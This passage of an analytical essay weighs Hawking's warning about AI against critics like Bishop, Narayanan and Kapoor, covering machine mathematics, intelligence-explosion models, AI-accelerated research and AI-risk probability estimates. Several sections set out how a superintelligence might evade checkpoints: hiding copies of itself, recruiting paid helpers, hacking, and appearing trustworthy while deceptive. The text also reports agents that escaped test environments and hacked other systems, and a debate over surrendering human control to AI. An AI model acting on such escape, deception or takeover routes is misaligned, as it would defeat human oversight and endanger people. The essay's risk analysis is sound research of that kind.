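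That record is a good reason to distrust any confident date, early or late. But a machine that arrives in 2100 could be as dangerous as one that arrives in 2030, so doubts about timing don't refute Hawking's first premise. The computer scientist Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths in London, rejected that premise because he thought no computer would ever have all the abilities of a human mind.

### Bishop's three arguments

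Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, argues that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight.

The argument about understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle, who knows no Chinese and imagines sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes them back. With a good enough rulebook, the people outside would think they were writing to a fluent speaker. Searle still wouldn't understand a word, and he argues that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either, because it has nothing he lacks. Bishop concludes that manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding.

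He calls his own argument about consciousness "Dancing with Pixies". In it, he tries to show that an absurd result follows if a robot can be conscious because of the program it runs.

1. During any short period, the program goes through a definite series of states, say A, B and C.
2. A rock also goes through a series of physical states, as its atoms move and its temperature changes. We can label three of these A, B and C.
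3. Under that labelling, the rock has gone through the same series as the robot. If the series made the robot conscious, it made the rock conscious too.
4. Other labels would give the rock other experiences, and the same goes for a cup of tea or a chair. Consciousness would be everywhere.
5. Bishop finds that incredible, so he rejects the idea that running a program could make anything conscious.

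His argument about mathematical insight relies on the Oxford physicist Roger Penrose, who started from a theorem by Kurt Gödel. Gödel considered systems of formal rules that cover basic arithmetic and never contradict themselves. For any such system, F, he showed how to construct a sentence, G, that is true exactly if F cannot prove it. F would contradict itself if it proved G, so it can't prove G, which means G is true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but a computer limited to F cannot prove it. Penrose concluded that mathematicians don't discover truths by following a program.

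Ahlstrom's Irish Times column, *Stephen Hawking’s warning on end of the human race is wrong*, made the related claim, with less argument, that "creativity is the preserve of the human mind". He observed that a chess program can't do a calculator's job, though he conceded that experts might see further than he did. The observation was fair in 2014, but a single language model can now do arithmetic, discuss chess openings and write articles.

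### What a machine does and what it experiences

Searle assumes that the replies from his room are as good as a fluent speaker's, and denies only that producing them involves understanding. If one of the notes asked how to seize a country's power stations and the rules produced an effective plan, the plan would work whether or not anyone in the room understood it.

The philosopher David Chalmers objected to the argument about pixies on the grounds that a program also determines what the robot would have done in other circumstances, and a rock has no such structure. Bishop has replied that a robot that felt pain surely wouldn't stop feeling it because engineers had deleted some instructions it wasn't going to use. Philosophers still disagree, but Hawking's argument doesn't depend on who is right. He feared that machines would redesign themselves and outcompete us, which wouldn't require them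 to feel anything.

Consciousness would matter to Hawking's argument if some abilities depended on it. Bishop thinks they do, and he speaks of a "humanity gap" that computers will never close. He also has some evidence about performance. Image-recognition programs misidentified pictures that researchers had altered too slightly for people to notice. If such a gap is permanent, there should be useful tasks that people can do but machines never learn.

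Bishop based a prediction on this gap. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons* reports him saying that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than that AI alone, and that this prevented a runaway explosion. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. If a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and a person's help raises this to 101, the person still contributes, but that doesn't stop the machine from reaching 200 next year. People could also contribute to runaway growth by helping each generation of machines build the next.

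Bishop, the critic who most directly denied Hawking's first premise, still accepted that there was a risk. He sits on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and fears weapons that choose their own targets because they are stupid. In an example he takes from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier might recognise what is happening, while a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Such systems could also provoke one another. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, raised the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. South Korea had installed robots with machine guns along its northern border in 2010, and Bishop worried that if North Korea did the same, a minor incursion could escalate into nuclear war. In *Fear artificial stupidity,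 not artificial intelligence*, he concludes that AI may threaten humanity's existence without ever becoming more intelligent than we are.

### Mathematics in 2026

Penrose's argument has a well-known weakness. The mathematician sees that G is true *if F never contradicts itself*, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. This may be obvious for a simple system, but nobody could tell by looking at a system complicated enough to describe everything a mathematician can do. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to a reasoner who does.

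Bishop's broader claim, that computers lack mathematical insight, was easier to defend until recently. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) calls it almost certainly the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

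The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day and described the volunteers' checks. Experts had already vetted the Lean version of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that version, and several checking programs, written independently in different languages, accepted the proof.

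On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which it credited to an internal Claude model. When a globe spins, each point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed a transformation that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how the site rebuilt the proof from scratch and ran it through three checkers, which all accepted it.

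These results don't strictly refute Penrose. He argued that people can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove, and both proofs are inside a formal system. A defender of Penrose could also say that Claude found them without real insight. But machines no longer need that kind of insight to solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians for generations, so whether they have it is irrelevant to Hawking's argument. The results count more heavily against Ahlstrom, unless finding a new proof doesn't count as creativity.

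People still contributed to both. Alpöge wrote of finding the first proof "working with Claude", which fits Bishop's view that a person and a machine do best together. Anthropic's researchers contributed much less to the second, confirming the argument and improving its presentation.

Explaining the Riemann proof to people has been slower. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide written with the help of three AI systems. Its second version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove, though the Lean code contains the full proof.

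Mathematics may also suit machines unusually well, because a program can check whether each step is right. A machine can therefore try a vast number of ideas and discard the failures without human help. But no program can check whether a research question is worth asking or a paper worth reading. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

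Bishop, borrowing from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, compared this kind of situation to a monkey climbing a tree, which gets a little nearer to the moon but will never reach it that way. Machine progress on the Riemann hypothesis might be the same kind of advance. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious. They found that agents could not *yet* do open-ended research, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests with better models. Their results are evidence against the claim that machines have already surpassed people at everything, but give little reason to think machines never will.

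### The intelligence explosion

Hawking's second premise is that machines may improve themselves quickly. Irving Good argued for this in 1965, starting with a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. According to an article in The Conversation, Ray Solomonoff, another AI pioneer, forecast in 1967 that people would go from no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to living with a very intelligent machine within "a month or so".

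Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement but not a speed. A simple model shows what the speed depends on. Let *I* stand for the machine's intelligence, and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*p*.

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and *p* measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further progress. If *p* is 1, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. If *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time.

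If *p* = 2 and *I* starts at 1, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *ct*). When *c* is 0.1 a year, intelligence doubles in the first 5 years, again in the next 2.5 and again in the next 1.25, and becomes infinite after 10 years. The table compares three machines that all start at 1 and initially improve by 10 per cent a year.

| | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = ½ | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
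| *p* = 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| *p* = 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

For most of the decade, an observer with rough measurements might not have been able to tell the machines apart. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something must eventually stop the third machine's improvement. The risk depends on whether it stops at twice human ability or at a thousand times.

Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not given enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He gives the example of computer chips. Economists have calculated that doubling a chip's density now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

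Suppose that, in the model, doubling a machine's intelligence doubles the research it does but also multiplies the work needed for each further 1 per cent of improvement by 2^*b*. Then *p* = 2 − *b*. If improvements never get harder, *b* is 0 and *p* is 2, as in the last row of the table. Growth is slower than exponential only if *b* is above 1, meaning that the work needed for each 1 per cent of improvement more than doubles whenever intelligence doubles.

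By that standard, chips are a bad example for Thorstad's argument. Their density doubled roughly 21 times while the research effort per doubling rose 18-fold, so *b* is only about 0.2. If machines did research in proportion to the density of their chips, *p* would be about 1.8 and the explosion would follow.

But Thorstad also argues that better hardware doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has produced only steady improvement. If doubling the density of chips raised a machine's research output by just 7 per cent, the same calculation would give a *p* of about 0.9, and there would be no explosion. He also expects progress to run into physical limits on chips and energy, and to slow to the pace of whatever the machine can't speed up. These arguments make an explosion uncertain, but they don't show that *p* is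 below 1 for AI research, where much of the progress comes from better software.

### AI that does AI research

AI companies now publish figures on how much of this work their own systems do. OpenAI estimated in November 2026 that its agents completed without help 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers changed which tasks they delegated over the same months, so part of the rise may reflect better choices.

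Success rates differ widely from these averages on some tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's staff also complained about the agents' research judgement. When asked about specific ideas behind one model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that an agent had helped to generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some evidence that the gap Kapoor and colleagues describe can narrow.

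The evaluator METR tried to measure how AI assistance affects AI progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually close access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, METR's estimate covers benchmarks with clearly defined tasks, which are the tasks AI does best.

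METR's figure cannot establish *p*, because nobody has a scale for measuring how much more intelligent Anthropic's models became over the period. If they became twice as intelligent, then 2^*p* = 1.9 and *p* is about 0.93, just too low for an explosion. If they became only 1.5 times as intelligent, *p* is about 1.6, which is high enough. Even if "twice" were right, METR's range would allow any *p* from about 0.6 to 1.5, and the calculation ignores any chips or staff that Anthropic added. The best recent measurement is therefore compatible with both Good's and Thorstad's positions.

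The work that agents can't do also limits the gain. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. If that work had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old speed, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To account for most of METR's figure of 1.9, Claude must also have sped up much of the work that people led. Even if agents did 90 per cent of the work instantly, the remaining tenth would limit the overall speedup to a factor of ten.

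OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort. By then, OpenAI had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced, and a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

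OpenAI also says that computing power may become a more important limit as other limits ease. Suppose a team spends 10 days designing an experiment that then takes 30 days to run on its chips. An agent that does the design in one day shortens the cycle from 40 days to 31, and a thousand more agents can't shorten it much further. New chips need factories, which take years to build. But a good enough researcher might get the same answer from a smaller experiment, or find a way to train a better model on the chips the company already has.

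## Whether greater intelligence would bring control over humanity

A machine that did better research than anyone alive would still have to turn its ideas into control over people who resisted it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls intelligent agency "an extremely powerful force" and compares building agents much more intelligent than us to playing with fire. Critics of Hawking's fifth premise think this view exaggerates what intelligence can do.

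Power here means the ability to bring about an outcome even when others resist it. A prisoner may understand the lock on her cell better than the guard does, but the guard has the key. Intelligence can lead to power, since it might help her win the guard over or make a key from a spoon, but she may still stay in the cell for life.

### Why clever people rarely rule

In May 2024 the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, announced a paper by its director, Milton Mueller, about the fallacies behind predictions that AI will wipe out humanity. One is the assumption that superior calculation would give a machine "unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions". A machine can't change the physical world by thinking alone. To cure a disease, it would need laboratories and patients as well as a theory, and to build a factory it would need land, money,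 permits and construction workers. Pinker made a similar objection in *Enlightenment Now*, comparing a power-hungry machine without human helpers to a brain in a vat.

A machine would need only enough control to defeat whoever opposed it, so "unlimited" sets the bar too high. But the objection still has force, because intelligence poorly predicts power among people. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then realising that this definition made Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Training a model to write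 excellent code needn't give it similar authority or trust.

Another of Patel's examples is less reassuring. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. An intelligent society can become powerful even if its cleverest members don't. Since developers can run thousands of copies of a model, an AI system may resemble Britain more than Trevithick. A reply that follows the essay makes this point, and adds that one system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which he finds more plausible than a single AI outthinking the world.

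### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for distinguishing intelligence from power. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained tools. They also point out that modern people differ little biologically from their remote ancestors, but can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better technology.

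Humans took a long time to accumulate technology, but chimpanzees had just as long and didn't. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an online essay, attributes our dominance to the intelligence that let us outcompete stronger animals. Intelligence seems to have been necessary for human power, but it produced that power very slowly. A machine might not take as long, because it could start by reading what people had already learned.

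Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages, and expect delays at each.

1. Invention is the development of new AI methods. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks.
2. Innovation turns methods into products. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because their makers had to collect experience safely on real roads.
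3. Adoption is the decision to use a product. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.
4. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through society. Electricity hardly raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

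The risk of harm slows the adoption of AI further. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests. But it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capability from becoming power. A company can give an agent access only to the files it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. A system would also have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would shut it down long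 before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might pass such tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to catch it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that hospitals buying software are among the most cautious adopters, and that the boldest adopters will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. That is a large omission if the question is whether machines could overpower people.

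The two groups are partly measuring different things. How soon AI makes a country richer depends on typical firms, while the danger depends more on the most reckless user, since one careless company or army might be enough to cause a disaster. A slow start also doesn't guarantee that later effects will be slow. The online reply *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

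Narayanan and Kapoor had changed their position somewhat by November 2026. In 2025 they wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". In their essay with Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, for early warning of its effects. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want to know whether regulators could make trials faster.

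However, the delays that hold back cures would also hold back a dangerous machine, so people will need other protection if reformers remove them. Kapoor and colleagues propose a broad set of defences, of which aligning models is only one, and call society's resilience the most neglected of them.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

Many people think we would have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous machine. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). According to this argument, a superintelligence would have to get past several checkpoints to threaten humanity, and people could intervene at each one.

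1. People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
2. They control the energy, chips and other resources it needs.
3. It depends on their labour until the economy is fully automated.
4. They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues assembled the argument from several critics. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful, tamper-proof computer was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors wrote that a superintelligence would protect people because it would need them, as we need plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?"

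If five safeguards fail independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the machine, its chance of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The risk can be much higher if the safeguards fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine seems trustworthy when it isn't. People might then build it, supply it, give it weapons and leave it on because they trusted it, and the risk would be close to 10 per cent. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares the danger to a coup, which is also hard to observe in advance because plotters try to look loyal until they are ready.

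The dependence Richards describes and the trade Salib and Goldstein propose would protect people only while the machine benefited from having them around. That protection might end once robots could make the machine's chips.

Swoboda and colleagues think that any checkpoint after the creation of a superintelligence would probably fail. The machine could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into military networks and hide copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. They infer some of this too readily from the definition of a superintelligence. Even the best persuader can fail to convince someone, and even the best hacker can't reach a missile without a network connection. Their point about power grids doesn't depend on superhuman ability, though, since people already hesitate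 to switch off systems they rely on.

They find the decision whether to build a superintelligence more promising, but it requires people to recognise the danger in time and to cooperate. The danger may be hard to recognise, because models have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict. Cooperation is also difficult. A single working off switch might save us, but a decision not to build works only if everyone makes it. If ten companies each had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, there would be about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one went ahead. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, no leading laboratory joined.

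Companies have since paused on their own. OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) how it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. So developers can stop when they choose to, but one company's pause may not delay dangerous capabilities by much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone them by a median of two to three days.

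### Workers, money and hacking

A machine that wanted power would have some advantages that no human conspirator has had. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but no human conspirator could recruit 10,000 skilled workers and have them finish the job within four days. However, the agents need many chips, and the owners of those chips can turn them off.

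Agents can also spend money. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes $20-a-month personal agents, called Dots, that browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect. An agent with money can hire people to do most jobs that require a body. For now the money belongs to users, who can disconnect the account if they notice something wrong.

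Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They regard existing tests as weak evidence because the subjects had little to lose; in one, the AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. The AI Futures Project answers that human ability is an arbitrary limit, since someone who had never left her village couldn't have imagined a speaker as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

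A machine might not need to be so persuasive. If it asked ten million people for help and one in a thousand agreed, it would have 10,000 helpers. If it paid them, they wouldn't obviously be acting against their own interests. But 9,990,000 people would have refused, and some of them would surely tell somebody. To keep its efforts secret, the machine would have to approach fewer people and persuade a larger share of them.

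An AI skilled enough at hacking could act without asking for permission. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI also helps defenders, who can use it to search their own systems for weaknesses before attackers do. Events in October 2026 support them. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported the fixes. Word of the flaws leaked early, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers.

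The AI in that case was working for the defenders. The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary precautions stop ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore check the loyalty of their staff as well as the security of their computers. If people rely on AI to guard their systems against other AI, they need to know whether the AI guarding them is loyal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026.

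A machine would still depend on people, because they run the mines, power stations and chip factories it needs. Even the AI Futures Project concedes that industry will be harder to automate than office work, because somebody has to build the robots and refit the factories, though it thinks these obstacles can be overcome. A machine that killed everyone today would soon stop working, which is the best reason to doubt a sudden takeover in the near future.

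### Power that people hand over

People might also lose control without a fight. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes one future in which machines rapidly destroy humanity and another in which they gradually accumulate power and resources until they control what happens. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known case for the slow version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that needs its citizens to pay taxes and fight wars has to keep them reasonably content. If machines did the work and the fighting, the government would have less reason to keep its citizens content, even if no machine had ever sought power.

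Narayanan and Kapoor take slow harms of this kind seriously, but think they are unlikely to be existential. They expect businesses to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while Uber had to sell its unit, notorious for neglecting safety. They admit that social media went differently, because researchers still can't agree how much harm the recommendation algorithms do. A gradual loss of human influence would probably be similarly hard to assess, since there would be no crash to investigate.

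Competition could also weaken human review. Someone who spends ten minutes on each decision can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so a firm whose agents made 10,000 decisions a day would need 209 reviewers. A rival that employed none would have lower costs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that systems requiring approval for every action tend either to make reviewers approve without scrutiny or to lose out to less safe alternatives. They prefer audits and automatic limits, which need fewer people. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. Those executives could still overrule the AI, but with less practice they might become worse at judging when they should.

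In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi say that even AI with human-level general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, some people will keep a place inside the institutions that govern everyone else, but the rest might still have little influence.

Handing decisions over to AI is an existential risk only if people can't take them back. If a town lets software run its traffic lights, engineers can restore the old timings the next day. If a country let AI run its army, courts and tax office for thirty years, most of the people who knew how to do those jobs would have retired, and the government might need the AI's help to replace it.

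In late November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand such power to a superintelligence. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. If Axios is right about the employees, the checkpoints argument has a further problem, because some of the people at the checkpoints might choose to let the AI pass.

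According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but harder to apply to tasks that machines do on a huge scale. An O'Reilly article that calls the paperclip story far-fetched, and advises only pulling the plug, gives the example of hiring. When employers rejected qualified women and minority applicants in the past, a person had to make each decision, but a machine can make those decisions on a huge scale. Similarly, a machine that decides bail for every defendant in the country is setting the country's bail policy, even though each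 decision is a single task.

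## How confident a denial of the risk can be, and whether warning does harm

A critic can find every argument for Hawking's warning unproven and still have no grounds for saying that the risk is zero. If she gives each of Hawking's five premises a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, she is about 97 per cent confident that the argument fails somewhere. But she still accepts a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, that all five are true.

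To get down to one chance in a million, she could leave four premises at 50 per cent and put the fifth at one in 62,500, which would take something close to a disproof. Or she could put all five at about 6 per cent, which is also demanding, because she would have to be 94 per cent sure that each premise is false even if all the earlier ones are true.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a calculation of this kind in 2021. He estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The table gives the probability of each step if the earlier steps have happened.

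| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands what power would bring it, and beats the best humans at tasks such as strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
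| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure about the third step. He thought developers would have good reasons not to use a system they distrusted, and that ordinary tests would expose many problems unless the system hid them. He put the fifth step at only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control.

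He called the result unstable. When he tried low and high figures for each step, the product ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied with his mood between 1 and 10 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10 per cent. Faster progress in AI can't fully explain the change, because raising the first step to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged gives only about 8 per cent. He had probably become more pessimistic about a later step too.

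### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) ask instead how humanity could survive, and give four main answers.

1. Scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because so much money and talent is going into AI, and because millions of systems of merely human ability might be dangerous enough.
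2. Humanity bans the research. Every country would have to keep to the ban, though each could gain by breaking it.
3. Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. The difficulty is that people and machines might compete for resources, and that people plan to control the machines.
4. Some systems would like to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them. Every method of doing this relies on something fallible, such as a human overseer or an off switch.

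Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 0.9 probability of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. At 0.5 the risk is about 6 per cent, and at 0.1 it is one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues think the one-in-10,000 figure is unreasonably optimistic, and that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that nobody will ever build extremely powerful AI would still need to be at least 75 per cent sure that humanity would survive it to keep the total risk at or below 5 per cent (0.2 × 0.25).

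They also mistakenly claim that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. That is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99 and 34 per cent, so the optimist's is only about three times the pessimist's.

Their figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because he stopped at 2070 and they consider the next few thousand years. They also count near-extinction and a loss of all meaningful choice as destruction, but not a future in which machines merely govern us. Rory Svarc disagreed with them and defended the third way of surviving. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubted that we could deter machines vastly more powerful than us.

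### What the sums hide

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes the earlier steps into account, which is hard to do in one's head. Suppose we are equally likely to live in an easy world, where each of the four safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of failing, or a hard world, where each has a 90 per cent chance. Taken alone, each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and multiplying the four chances gives about 6 per cent. The true risk is about 33 per cent, the average of 0.01 per cent in the easy world and 66 per cent in the hard one. It is higher because the first failure tells us that we are probably in the hard world, which raises the second safeguard's chance of failing to 82 per cent. Carlsmith worried about the same mistake in his own estimate.

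The choice of steps also affects the result. Carlsmith suspected that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer argument gets a lower total. Five extra steps at 80 per cent each would cut his estimate from 5.1 per cent to 1.7 per cent. He tried shorter versions of the argument, and versions framed around things going well, but thought he was too used to his six steps for this to be much of a test. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen without all six steps occurring, and would have added a percentage point or two for that.

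A list of ways to survive can similarly favour optimists, since each addition lowers the risk. But someone could just as well list things that must all go right. With four items at 90 per cent each, the risk is 0.01 per cent if any one is enough to save us, and 34 per cent if we need all four.

Any one item on Cappelen and colleagues' list would be enough, but it would have to last for thousands of years. If oversight had only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of failing within a thousand years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Calculations like this can help identify which step two people disagree about, but they can't make a guess about any single step more reliable.

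### What researchers estimate

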